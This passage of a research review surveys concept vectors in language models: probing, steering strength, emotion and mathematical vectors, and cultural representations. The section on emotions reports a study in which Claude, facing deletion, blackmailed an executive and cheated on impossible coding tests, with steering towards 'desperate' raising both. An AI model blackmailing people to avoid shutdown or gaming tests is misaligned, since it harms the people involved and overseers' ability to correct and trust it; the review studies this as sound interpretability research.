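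Misleading vocabulary is an even harder test. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that use Llama-3.1-8B's activations to predict which capabilities a query requires. On 220 queries written so that surface cues pointed to the wrong answer, the probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three methods that used only the text. Activations can therefore contain information that those three methods do not detect in the wording.

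Probes don't always detect meaning, however. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), classifiers for malicious prompts wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. Classifiers using activations from the middle of Gemma-3-4b-it were 99.7% accurate on familiar data but only 38.4% accurate on new data. Accuracy dropped similarly with the first and last layers, so choosing a middle layer didn't help.

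Researchers should also leave out whole languages and authors when they build the vectors. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes for language learners' proficiency. On a measure of agreement with the true grades, the probes beat a baseline by 0.141 on average when the test texts came from the same collections as the training texts, but by only 0.043 when they came from other collections. This was apparently because the probes had learned which languages and topics went with which grades. Scherbakov and colleagues' vectors passed the corresponding tests for sorting stories, but only with stories by two language models.

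To test clusters, the vectors compared should come from different sources. A researcher could build the honesty vector from Mandarin stories by one writer and the candour vector from English stories by another, so that neither shared words nor shared writing habits could make the vectors similar. The stories that Scherbakov and colleagues released would already allow this for two writing models and five languages. The last step would be to make a second table of cosines from word statistics, use it to predict the model's table, and run the clustering algorithm on what the prediction leaves unexplained. Gangloff did the equivalent for distances between mathematical structures and found nothing left unexplained. If honesty and candour still grouped together, the model would have to represent something they share beyond the words of the stories.

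## Does the model use these directions when it writes?

A concept vector that reflects meaning may still have no influence on what the model writes. For example, a vector could show whether a text is honest even if the model relies on something else to write honestly. Researchers test whether a vector has influence by steering the model with it and checking whether the text changes.

### How hard to push

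The usual formula is

h′ = h + αnv

Here h is the activation, v is the concept vector scaled to length 1, n is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and α is the strength. Multiplying by n makes strengths roughly comparable between layers and models. With α = 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical activation.

A large α ruins the text because the added vector outweighs the original activation. Later layers rescale each activation to a standard size before processing it, which shrinks the original content. If v is at a right angle to an activation of typical length, α = 0.1 turns the activation by 6 degrees and leaves the original content at 99.5% of its size after rescaling. At α = 0.5 the turn is 27 degrees and 89% remains, while at α = 2 the turn is 63 degrees and 45% remains. The model also continues from its own distorted text, so errors build up.

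The meaning of α depends on how the researcher measures n. Scherbakov and colleagues normally measured it on the model's answers. In a test of 20 concepts in seven languages, they measured it on the prompts instead and included the first token, which made n 10 to 16 times as large. A nominal α of 0.25 was therefore at least 2.5 on their usual scale. At that strength and above, the only concept that appeared in the text was speaking in the first person, which the model expressed by repeating "I".

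### Emotions change Claude's choices

The clearest evidence that a model uses concept vectors comes from research on emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and turned the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

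The team then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured how strongly the emotion vectors were active on the words describing it. Activities that scored higher on the "blissful" vector tended to have higher Elo scores (r = 0.71), and those that scored higher on "hostile" tended to have lower ones (r = −0.74). To test whether the vectors also affect the choices, the researchers added them to the words describing half of the activities, at a strength of 0.5 in several middle layers, and left the other half unchanged. "Blissful" raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that starts level with another would win 77% of the time after gaining 212 points and 15% after losing 303.

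Across the 35 emotions the researchers tested this way, the effect of steering closely followed the earlier correlation between the emotion and Claude's preferences (r = 0.85). This is stronger evidence than either example alone, because it shows that readings from the vectors predict the effects of steering with them. It is weaker evidence about individual emotions, because the valence axis alone could produce much of the pattern if pleasant emotions raise preferences and unpleasant ones lower them. Some of the effect may also come from a change in how the model interprets the activity, since the researchers added the vectors to the activity's description.

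Emotion vectors also changed what Claude did in longer tasks. In one scenario, Claude faced deletion and had learned from emails that an executive was having an affair. Without steering, it resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. In another scenario, Claude was given seven coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, so it had to admit this or cheat.

| Behaviour | Towards "desperate" | Away from "desperate" | Towards "calm" | Away from "calm" |
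|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail (strength 0.05) | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheating on tests (strength 0.1) | about 70% | about 5% | about 10% | about 65% |

Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both made blackmail less common, so the effects don't depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant. They also don't always grow with steering strength. With the "angry" vector, blackmail was most frequent at a strength of about 0.025. At 0.1, Claude told the whole company about the affair, so it had nothing left to threaten the executive with.

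Steering with a vector can also change the model's behaviour without the vector's concept showing in the text. On one coding task, steering towards "desperate" raised the rate of cheating from 30% to 100%, but the example that Sofroniew and colleagues describe contains no visible sign of desperation.

### Steering with a thousand pairs

Scherbakov and colleagues tested steering on far more concepts. For 1,035 of their pairs, a language model wrote 24 prompts that raised the subject without favouring either pole. They steered three models towards each pole at three strengths, in every layer of the middle third. A judge model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept (c), how relevant it was to the prompt (i) and how fluent it was (f). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

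H = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. A fluent, relevant answer that only partly expresses the concept scores 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 1.5.

The table gives each model's average score at its best combination of layer and strength. It also shows how often answers became repetitive at α = 0.5. An answer counts as repetitive if more than 30% of its three-word sequences are repeats.

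| Model | Average score (out of 2) | Repetitive answers, towards first pole | Repetitive answers, towards second pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.24 | 16.6% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.27 | 5.5% | 19.1% |
| gemma-2-9b | 1.18 | 0.6% | 1.9% |

The second pole is usually the undesirable one, such as deception. Stronger steering made the concept clearer but lowered relevance and fluency. In Qwen, the improvement over unsteered answers was largest at α = 0.25 for the second pole, while in the other two models it kept growing up to 0.5.

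The vectors therefore steer many kinds of concept, but the averages overstate the effect because an unsteered answer can also express a pole. For example, an answer about a mistake at work might admit the mistake without any steering. So Scherbakov and colleagues also compared each steered answer with an unsteered one to the same prompt.

Part of the effect is a change in vocabulary. For 20 pairs in Qwen, the team counted how often answers used the 20 words most typical of the stories about each concept. These made up 1.87% of the words in unsteered answers and 3.99% in answers steered at α = 0.5. The increase was only loosely related to the steering score (rank correlation 0.36), so adding typical words isn't enough to express a concept well.

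Prompting often works better than steering. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compares ways of detecting concepts and steering towards them. According to Gangloff's summary, difference in means detected concepts best but steered less well than prompting or fine-tuning. Appapogu and colleagues also found that a prompt worked better than steering with a single direction for days of the week in three models. One likely reason is that a prompt can change each token's activation differently, while steering adds the same vector to all of them.

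### Mathematical concepts barely steer

Gangloff found much weaker effects in mathematics. He took texts about a narrow concept and steered the model with the vector of a broader one, like pushing a text about squares towards rectangles. He tested twelve such pairs at steering strengths from 0.005 to 2, using models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

To measure the effect, he ran each steered text through the model again without steering and scored it on the broader concept's vector. In the larger model, the score changed in the direction of the steering only at strengths between 0.15 and 0.55. In the smaller one, the range began at 0.36 for adding the vector and 0.24 for subtracting it. Weaker steering had no effect, and stronger steering made the text incoherent. At a strength of 1.3, even subtracting the vector raised the concept's score, by 28 to 209 standard deviations, so the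 score no longer measured the effect of steering.

Even within the working range, readers would hardly notice the effect of steering. Gangloff tested this on everyday mathematical questions. When he inserted one sentence about the concept into an unsteered answer, without naming the concept, the answer's score rose by 0.15 standard deviations. A judge model picked the edited answer as more about the concept 33 percentage points more often than the original. Steering raised the score by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge found no difference in 95 to 98% of comparisons. The vector can therefore change how the model processes a text without making the text more about the concept.

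Steering had a visible effect only where the concept was already relevant. In the smaller model's texts about the narrower concept, the broader concept's name appeared 0.51 times per hundred words without steering. Adding the broader concept's vector raised this rate to as much as 0.73, and subtracting the vector lowered the rate to as little as 0.33.

### Reading vectors and writing vectors

To explain why emotions steer so much better, Gangloff distinguishes two directions for each concept. The reading vector is the ordinary concept vector, which shows whether a text is about the concept. The writing vector is the direction that most increases the model's score for the concept's name as the next word.

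He calculated the writing vector by working backwards from the end of the model:

w = Jᵀ(g ⊙ u)

Here u is the output vector for the name, and g is a set of weights that the model applies before scoring words. J describes how a small change at the chosen layer changes the final activation, averaged over ordinary news texts. Multiplying by its transpose, Jᵀ, turns a direction at the end of the model into the best direction to push at the chosen layer.

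Suppose each activation has two numbers, the later layers swap them, and the model writes "ring" when the second number is large at the end. To make the model write "ring", a researcher must increase the first number at an earlier layer, so the writing vector is (1, 0). If texts about rings differ from other texts by (0.02, 1) at that layer, the reading vector is (0.02, 1), and its cosine with the writing vector is 0.02. The reading vector identifies texts about rings well, but it would have to be 50 times as long as the writing vector to promote the word equally.

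Mathematical concepts in the real models are much like this example. The median cosine between their reading and writing vectors was 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.01 in the larger one. For 48 emotions, the averages were 0.06 and 0.09, which are still small but require the reading vector to be only 11 to 18 times as long as the writing vector.

Gangloff also tested whether a reading vector points towards its own name more than towards other names. He drew random sets of 12 concepts and checked whether each reading vector had its highest cosine with its own writing vector, which would happen about 8% of the time by chance. The first two rows of the table include only concepts with single-token names. The last row gives the median position of the name, or its first token, among all the tokens that steering with the reading vector promotes.

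| | Emotions | Mathematical concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Own name identified, 32-billion-parameter model | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Own name identified, 7-billion-parameter model | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Position of the name, 32-billion-parameter model | 20–40 | 1,900–3,700 for everyday words such as "ring", 16,000–29,000 for the rest |

Shared axes such as valence don't explain the result for emotions, because removing the two largest components did not lower the identification rate. The difference between the two domains is also a matter of degree. The ten mathematical concepts with the highest cosines had cosines similar to those of emotions, and their median positions were 13 in the smaller model and 131 in the larger one.

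Gangloff suggests that an emotion gives a text a tone, which affects almost any next word, while the next word in a mathematical text is often a connecting word like "therefore", whatever concept the text is about. This would also explain why emotion vectors made by averaging over texts steer the model well.

The comparison is limited because only 15 of the mathematical concepts had single-token names and Gangloff did not repeat his text-generation experiments with emotions. Writing a concept's name is also just one way to use it. A model could use the vector for "group" to choose the next step of a proof without mentioning groups, just as Claude cheated without sounding desperate. His results show that steering success in one domain doesn't carry over to another, but they don't show that models ignore these directions.

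### Are concept directions different from random ones?

Any large enough push changes the output, so a concept vector should have more effect than a random vector of the same length. One reason to expect a difference is that models seem to ignore many small changes. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the activation at the last token of one prompt, just after the first layer, and moved it in small steps to that of another prompt:

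h(t) = a + t(b − a)

Here a and b are the two activations, and t runs from 0 to 1. At each step, the researchers let the model continue and measured how far its final activation had moved.

Two prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in "very" or "in". Between the two, the final activation hardly changed at first, jumped partway, and then hardly changed again. For prompts with similar meanings, such as a sentence ending in "mist" or "dust", it changed steadily. Janiak and colleagues conclude that activations lie in stable regions, within which small changes have little effect. The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, and untrained models had none. The team saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

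Stable regions could explain why weak steering had no effect in Gangloff's experiments. But Janiak and colleagues moved between the activations of real prompts and didn't compare concept directions with random ones.

A preliminary experiment on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B compared contrastive directions with random ones. The researchers calculated the contrastive directions as differences in mean activations between English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, and male and female, using 30 matched prompts for each side. They rotated the activation at a prompt's last token towards each direction without changing its length, then measured the effect near the end of the model. The contrastive directions had a strong effect at much smaller angles than the random directions did. The random directions were differences between the activations of unrelated web texts, which are a harder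 baseline than vectors of random numbers.

This is good evidence that models respond unusually strongly to some contrastive directions, but these three contrasts may be favourable cases. Switching from English to Mandarin changes almost every possible next word, whereas switching from honesty to deception may change very few. The researchers also made the change in early layers, while most concept vectors come from later ones.

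Evidence from the middle layers gives less support to the idea that the model uses these directions. Scherbakov and colleagues found that multilayer perceptrons shrink concept vectors less than random ones, but shrink them almost as much as other directions along which activations vary equally. In Gangloff's experiments with uncentred vectors, random directions changed a text's scores across all the mathematical concepts about as much as concept vectors did. A fair control is therefore a vector of the same length as the concept vector, along which activations naturally vary by the same amount.

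### How to test the whole arrangement

Steering with one vector doesn't show that the model uses the arrangement of clusters.

Some results suggest that steering also affects neighbouring concepts. When Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude complete "He feels", steering with the "loving" vector gave "happy and proud", and steering with the "afraid" vector gave "trapped and desperate". When Scherbakov and colleagues steered Llama away from fear and towards calm, an answer about the future began "I'm excited to share", which is positive in tone but not especially calm.

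Other results don't match the map. "Happy" and "sad" differ greatly in valence, yet both reduced blackmail. Gangloff found that vectors partway between two mathematical concepts produced neither a switch from one to the other nor a blend. When he added the monoid-to-group step to texts about monoids, their group score rose by 0.42 standard deviations and their monoid score fell by 0.59. But most similar steps between other structures had little effect.

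A direct test would steer with many concepts and measure the effect of each on all the others:

1. Make vectors for 100 concepts and a table of the cosines between them.
2. Steer the model with each vector on the same neutral prompts, at a strength that keeps the text fluent.
3. Have a judge that doesn't know which vector was added rate every text on all 100 concepts, and subtract the ratings for control directions.
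4. Calculate the rank correlation between the table of effects and the table of cosines, leaving out each concept's effect on itself.

A high correlation would show that steering affects nearby concepts most, but this could be just because their meanings are similar. For example, an honest text usually seems candid too, however the model came to write it. The researcher should therefore make a third table by asking for each concept in the prompt instead of steering, and check whether the cosines still predict the effects of steering after controlling for this table.

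The next step separates what neighbouring vectors share from what distinguishes them. Suppose honesty is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and candour is (0.8, 0, 0.6), so their cosine is 0.64. The first coordinate represents what the whole cluster shares after the researcher removes valence. If the model uses this arrangement, steering along (1, 0, 0) should make the text more honest and more candid, while steering along (0, 1, 0) should make it more honest but not more candid. If steering along (1, 0, 0) affects neither concept, the cluster may only reflect similarities between the stories.

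Finally, steering shows what a direction can do when a researcher adds it, which may differ from what it does in ordinary use. To test ordinary use, the researcher can remove the shared direction, s, scaled to length 1:

h′ = h − (h · s)s

Gangloff tried a similar removal with single mathematical concepts. Removal lowered the concepts' scores more cleanly than subtracting a fixed amount did, though the judge detected no change specific to the concept. For the honesty cluster, the researcher would remove the shared direction while the model answers ordinary questions. The model relies on what honesty and candour have in common if this makes its answers less honest and less candid but no less punctual or fluent, and removing a control direction has no such effect.

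## How are culturally specific concepts represented?

Texts from different cultures can differ in language, the country they describe, the background facts they rely on (cultural knowledge) and what they present as right or important (cultural values). One contrastive pair can easily mix all four. Suppose a story in Japanese describes a dinner in Osaka where the pumpkin is green and a guest who dislikes it praises it to spare the cook embarrassment. A story in English describes a dinner in Ohio where the pumpkin is orange and the guest says she doesn't like it. If the four differences are equally large and at right angles, the vector between the stories is (1, 1, 1, 1), and its cosine with each of the four directions is only 0.5. A researcher could label this vector "Japanese culture" or "saving face", although three-quarters of its squared length would come from something else.

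### Do languages share concepts?

Some of the best evidence that languages share concepts comes from activation patching. In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2025), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues had models translate single words and copied activations between prompts with different words and languages. They could change the concept and the language of the answer independently. The models also translated a word better when the researchers replaced its activation with the average of its activations across several languages. If each language had its own representation of "lemon", averaging them should have made translation worse.

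The shared concepts may lie closer to English than to other languages. Schut, Gal and Farquhar examined which output words a model's activations most resembled as it processed French, German, Dutch and Mandarin in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think in English?* (2025). For words that carry much of a sentence's meaning, the activations resembled English words first and words of the target language only in later layers. Steering also worked better with vectors made from English texts, even when the model's input and output were in another language.

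These findings are compatible, because a space shared by all languages could still lie closest to the language that dominates the training data. However, an activation could resemble an English word without having that word's cultural associations. For example, the activation for a Japanese pumpkin might resemble the word "pumpkin" whether the model represents the vegetable as green or orange.

To measure how much the language of the stories changes a contrast, Scherbakov and colleagues subtracted one side of each matched pair of stories from the other and compared the differences across their five languages. Mandarin stood out from the other four. At layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, the differences from Mandarin stories were separable from the rest with a median AUROC of 0.942, and at matching depths the median was 0.979 in Llama and 0.990 in Gemma. The team then subtracted the average difference in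 the other four languages from the average difference in Mandarin. In the middle layers, the resulting offset was 9 to 12% as long as the full concept vector.

A 12% offset turns a vector by at most about 7 degrees, so the vectors should still work across languages. As expected, the median AUROC was 0.997 to 0.999 in the tests that left out one language at a time. This median covers all five languages, so it doesn't show how well the method did on Mandarin alone. The true offset may be larger, because a vector from one language is typically about 18 degrees from the vector from the other four, which corresponds to an offset of roughly 30%. These two measurements are hard to reconcile, especially as Mandarin is the language that stands out.

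Much of the Mandarin offset probably has little to do with culture. Mandarin already stands out in the token embeddings, before any layer has processed the text. The offsets for different concepts also share a direction that accounts for 18 to 25% of their variation, as one would expect from a general effect of Mandarin words or script. Scherbakov and colleagues wrote every concept's description in English, and the model wrote the setups in English. The Mandarin stories therefore express contrasts defined in English, and can't show which contrasts a Chinese writer would have chosen.

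This limitation matters most for concepts like honour, shame and saving face, whose six pairs were among the slowest to give stable vectors. This may be because the two sides of each pair are worded similarly. For example, a guest who praises a dish out of tact uses much the same words as one who means it. Across all the pairs, those with more similar vocabulary tended to take longer to give stable vectors (rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.65), but this doesn't establish why these six were slow.

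The vectors also seem to apply beyond the languages of the stories. In Qwen3-8B, 376 vectors promoted output tokens in writing systems that appear in none of the stories. The cooperation vector, for example, promoted the Korean word *hamkke*, "together".

### Knowledge that appears when a prompt names the country

A model can have cultural knowledge and not use it. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour pumpkins are. It answered orange, but changed its answer to green when they asked about pumpkins in Japan.

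To measure this effect, they wrote questions about names, cities and customs with two possible answers, one American and one from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh. They asked each question in the local language without context, and in English after a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". In most cases, naming the country raised the share of local answers by more than 10 percentage points. The largest increase was 68 points, for Bengali questions in Aya-8B, a model designed for many languages. For GPT-4o, the increases for the four countries were 7 to 15 points.

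A single word can have much the same effect as naming the country. The researchers added the name of a local dish, currency, city or object to questions in the local language. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the gap for French questions from 34 points to 9. Mentioning omakase in one story therefore changes the country, even if no country is named.

Veselovsky and colleagues also made steering vectors for Gemma-2-9B. They ran each question with and without the sentence about where the user lives, kept the cases where that sentence changed the answer to the local one, and took the difference between the two average activations at the last token. Steering worked best from about layer 19 to layer 28 of 42. The table shows how often the model gave the local answer with a vector made only from questions about people's names.

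| Type of question | No steering | Vector from names | Country named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 55% | 77% | 91% |
| Cities | 47% | 90% | 100% |
| Cultural facts from CulturalBench | 74% | 80% | 88% |
| Cultural questions written by OpenAI's o1-preview | 48% | 62% | 84% |

The vector for a country therefore represents more than its typical first names. Vectors from English questions also worked on questions in other languages. Vectors made by subtracting the English version of a question from its translation worked less well, which suggests that changing a question's language is a poor substitute for changing its cultural context.

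The team then tested whether one vector could work for every culture. For each country, they averaged the other countries' vectors. Adding this average raised the share of local answers from 53% to 69% for Russia and from 56% to 68% for Turkey. It also raised the share of American answers to questions about the United States from 52% to 61%, so it may strengthen whichever culture the prompt already suggests. The United States result counts against the explanation that the average simply represents "not American", which was possible because the alternative was always American.

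Steering is less reliable than naming the country in the prompt. In longer texts, however, steering produced stories that were more varied and, according to a judge model, less stereotyped than those from prompts that named a country. Steering also lowered scores by 2 to 4 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 8 to 11 points on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

### Recognising a sky god and naming one

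Myths allow a stricter test because many traditions have figures with the same role. For example, Zeus is the Greek sky god and Ukko is the Finnish one. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, August 2026) tested 18 open models using 27 such roles in ten traditions.

The researchers first gave each model a sentence with the figure's name and role but no mention of the culture, and trained a linear probe to identify the culture from the activations at the name. They then asked the model for the name, both with ten options and without any.

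| Test | What the model receives | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe identifies the culture | Name and role | 79% |
| Model picks the name | Culture, role and ten names | 67% |
| Model supplies the name | Culture and role | 26% |

Chance is 10% in the first two tests, and a classifier that used only the spelling of the names reached 60% on the first. Seventeen of the 18 probes did significantly better than that. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the cultural distinctions but lose them when producing an answer.

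The results support a narrower conclusion, because the probe receives the figure's name while free answering requires the model to recall it. A model could recognise Ukko as Finnish without being able to name the Finnish sky god. The multiple-choice test doesn't require recall either. All ten options have the same role in different traditions, so the model only has to pick the Finnish-sounding name. The 41-point drop from choosing to naming may therefore come from difficulty with recall as much as from a failure to express knowledge.

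The study also only partly supports the idea that models replace less familiar figures with Greek or Roman ones. When the models chose a wrong option for a Roman figure, they chose the Greek counterpart 49% of the time, compared with about 11% expected by chance. But Greek and Roman gods are unusually easy to confuse. In free answers, when a model got all five phrasings of a question wrong, the first words of its answers matched only 1.1% of the time, so it had no fixed substitute.

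The effect of the question's language varied by tradition. Models scored 24 points higher in English than in Modern Greek on Greek myths, and 18 points higher in English than in Arabic on Egyptian myths. They scored slightly higher in Finnish than in English on Finnish myths (6 points), and in Mandarin than in English on Chinese myths (7 points). These two differences are small, since two sets of English questions about Mesopotamian myths differed by 4 points. Chelombitko and colleagues suggest that the results depend on which language people mostly use to study each tradition today. Language and culture can also be only loosely connected, as in Egypt, where the myths are far older than the use of Arabic.

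Asking in both languages and accepting a correct answer in either raised accuracy by 8 points over the better single language. For the 12 models with enough English phrasings to check, the gain came from changing language rather than from asking more often.

### Which country does an unmarked prompt suggest?

Cultural Embeddings is a method that describes a country by the internal features of a language model that are typical of it. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (March 2026) collected 4,334 statements about 22 countries and used sparse autoencoders to split language models' activations on these statements into features. They kept the features most informative about the country, averaged them over each country's statements, and subtracted the average over all countries.

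Many of the features make sense. One for olives and olive oil is common to Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey, and one for tea is active for 18 of the 22 countries, most strongly for England, China and Turkey. Features for British identity are less active than average in texts about East Asia. Khanuja and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents a culture partly through what is absent. But subtracting the average guarantees that some features will fall below it, so this pattern is weak evidence about how the model works.

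The team then gave Gemma-2-9B creative writing prompts that mentioned no country. In 33.1% of the responses, the features were closest to those for the United States, and in 26.9% they were closest to those for the United Kingdom. This doesn't mean that about 60% of the stories were set in those two countries, and readers could classify the responses differently.

Naming countries in the prompts reduced the two countries' combined share to about 35%, and steering made the distribution more even still. The steering result is partly circular, because the steering vectors and the measure of success both came from the same country profiles. Separate ratings by two judge models avoid this problem. In 48% of comparisons, the judges rated the steered story more faithful to the culture than the unsteered story from a prompt that named the country. They rated it less faithful in 24%, and the rest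 were ties.

Steering alone did not work for every country. For Egypt, it won 5 comparisons, tied 9 and lost 11. Steering with a prompt that also named Egypt won 13, tied 7 and lost 5. The Egyptian vector may add relevant details without making clear which country they belong to.

### Early, middle or late?

Researchers have found cultural information at very different depths. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for individual neurons, which are single numbers inside a layer's attention or MLP. They estimated how much each neuron contributes to a correct answer:

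score = n × ∂P/∂n

Here n is the neuron's value and P is the probability of the correct answer. The product approximates how much P would fall if the neuron were set to zero.

Two controls removed neurons that had high scores for reasons other than cultural knowledge. The researchers subtracted each neuron's score on prompts that kept the answer options and instructions but omitted the question. They also dropped neurons that mattered in a reading test where the answer was a country named in the passage, since such neurons could be responding to the word "Mexico" without encoding any knowledge about Mexico.

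Fewer than 1% of neurons remained, mostly in the MLPs of early to middle layers. Switching off these neurons in Gemma-3-12B lowered accuracy on cultural questions from 64% to 38%, where chance is 25%. Switching off the same number of random neurons left accuracy at 64%. The effect was less specific in Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy on general common-sense questions also fell from 77% to 52%.

Neurons for a particular country also affected answers about related countries. Switching off the neurons for Mexico did the most damage to answers about Mexico, followed by answers about Spain. Even the highest-scoring general neuron in Gemma-3-12B contributed to only 29% of the questions, so it seems to encode specific knowledge rather than a general signal that culture is relevant.

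Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026), in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that were more active for one culture than for others, and more active when a question named the culture than when it didn't. Removing ten of these features at layer 23 of Gemma-2-9B lowered accuracy on cultural questions from 57% to 31%, while removing ten random features had little effect. But most random features are almost inactive, so ten equally active features unrelated to culture would be a fairer control.

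Zou and colleagues also compared ordinary questions with fill-in-the-blank versions. In early layers, the top features depended more on the format than on the culture. From about layer 19, prompts about the same culture in different formats shared more top features than prompts about different cultures did. The best layer for steering differed greatly between models, as the table shows.

| Study | What the researchers looked for | Where they found it |
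|---|---|---|
| Yamamoto and colleagues | Neurons that contribute to cultural answers | Early to middle layers of six models |
| Zou and colleagues | Layer where removing features does most damage | Layer 23 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B |
| Zou and colleagues | Layer chosen for steering by the same criterion | Layer 25 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, layer 4 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Layers where steering produces local answers | Layers 19 to 28 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B |
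| Chelombitko and colleagues | Point where the correct name starts to appear as the top prediction | 88 to 97% of the depth in 18 models |

Some of these results are compatible because they concern different steps. An early MLP could add a fact about Japanese food to the residual stream, a steering vector could change that information in a middle layer, and the name of a dish could become the most likely next word only near the final layer. This doesn't explain the difference Zou and colleagues found between Gemma and Llama, because they used the same method on both.

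In another study, Namazifard and Galke located culture neurons in the upper layers. Yamamoto and colleagues could not reproduce those results in Gemma-3-12B, and the neurons they found with the same method had almost no effect on cultural questions. They suggest that those neurons respond to characteristic words instead of supplying knowledge. The middle layers are therefore a reasonable place to look for cultural vectors, but the evidence doesn't support a single "culture layer".

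### One dilemma, two choices

Cultural values are harder to test than knowledge because there is no correct answer, and models often decline to give an opinion. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) therefore turns survey questions into dilemmas. For example, a question about how important religion is becomes a dilemma about a company that may replace religious holidays with days off that employees choose themselves. The model must support or oppose the change.

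The dilemmas cover two axes from the World Values Survey, a large international survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival (an emphasis on security) to self-expression. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the dilemmas, and the researchers selected 600. They measured a model's preference from the scores it gave to the two answer letters:

P = exp(z₊) / (exp(z₊) + exp(z₋))

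Here z₊ is the score for the secular or self-expressive answer, and z₋ is the score for the other answer. If the scores are 2 and 1, P is 0.73.

Each vector is the average difference in activations between paired prompts that contain the same dilemma followed by different answers. The shared dilemma cancels out and neither prompt names a country, so the vector is much closer to a pure contrast in values than the difference between a story from Osaka and one from Ohio would be. In three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, steering worked best in four layers between 29% and 53% of the depth.

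When Dang and colleagues steered along one axis, the answers also moved along the other, by 0.72 to 0.81 times as much on average. Steering alone can't distinguish between two possible explanations. The models may have learned a real association, since countries' values on the two axes are correlated in the survey (r = 0.47). The overlap could also come from the contrastive pairs. For example, support for legal abortion counts as secular in the survey, but an answer that defends it may also express the value of individual choice.

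The dilemmas seem to measure some values better than others. In a check with 65 people in Vietnam, survey answers correlated significantly with choices in the matching dilemmas on six of ten topics. The correlation was 0.65 for the importance of God and 0.58 for respect for authority. For trust it was −0.30, so people who expressed more trust in the survey tended to make the less trusting choices. A vector made from the trust dilemmas might represent something other than trust, at least for Vietnamese readers.

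### What should the contrast be?

The values study uses concepts with natural opposites, but many cultural concepts, such as a pumpkin dish or Ukko, have none. As with other concepts, the vector depends on what the researcher subtracts, and each method these studies use to choose a contrast has a weakness.

Veselovsky and colleagues subtracted the same question without a country. This keeps the topic the same but treats the unmarked question as culturally neutral. Their results for the United States show that it isn't simply American either. Gemma-2-9B chose the American answer to English questions 52% of the time without any context and 88% of the time when "I live in the United States" was added. The model's cultural default also depends on the task, since the same model leaned strongly towards the United States and the United Kingdom in Khanuja and colleagues' open-ended stories.

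Suppose a model represents each text with two numbers, the first for American content and the second for Turkish content. A Turkish text is at (0, 1), an American one at (1, 0), and an unmarked one at (0.6, 0.1). Subtracting the unmarked text from the Turkish one gives (−0.6, 0.9), so about 31% of the vector's squared length comes from the lack of American content. Subtracting the unmarked text from the American one gives (0.4, −0.1), which is less than half as long. A researcher comparing the lengths could conclude that the model represents Turkish culture more strongly, although the two cultures were equally distinct before the subtraction.

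Khanuja and colleagues instead subtracted the average of all the other countries. This avoids treating any single country as neutral, but the average depends on which countries are on the list. Seven of their 22 entries are mainly English-speaking (Australia, Canada, England, Ireland, Scotland, the United Kingdom and the United States), and none is in sub-Saharan Africa. A vector for Thailand would therefore partly represent how Thailand differs from the English-speaking world, and adding African countries to the list would change it.

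To separate language from culture, a researcher can write about both countries in both languages. If JU stands for the average activation on Japanese texts about the United States, and the other three combinations follow the same pattern, then

culture = ½[(JJ − JU) + (EJ − EU)]

language = ½[(JJ − EJ) + (JU − EU)]

Suppose each of the four averages has two numbers, the first for language and the second for culture, with JJ = (1, 1), JU = (1, −1), EJ = (−1, 1) and EU = (−1, −1). Subtracting EU from JJ gives (2, 2), which mixes language and culture. The formulas separate them, giving (0, 2) for culture and (2, 0) for language. The researcher should also compare JJ − JU with EJ − EU before averaging them. If these differences point in different directions, the model's representation of Japanese culture depends on the language, and a single vector would hide this.

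A vector for Japan also encodes food, names and places, so isolating a norm such as saving face requires a narrower contrast. Two stories could be set at the same dinner in Osaka, with a guest praising the same green pumpkin. If she wants to spare the cook embarrassment in one story and wants a favour from him in the other, the contrast would separate saving face from flattery. Replacing the second story with one where the guest criticises the food would separate tact from bluntness, and the resulting vector might have different neighbours.

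The same approach works for concepts that have no one-word translation. The stories can show the behaviour without using the word, so the writer doesn't have to substitute the nearest English term. People from the culture should then check whether the first story shows the concept and whether the second is a contrast they recognise. An automatic check could miss these problems, for example by passing a word-for-word translation that turns saving face into ordinary politeness.

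### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

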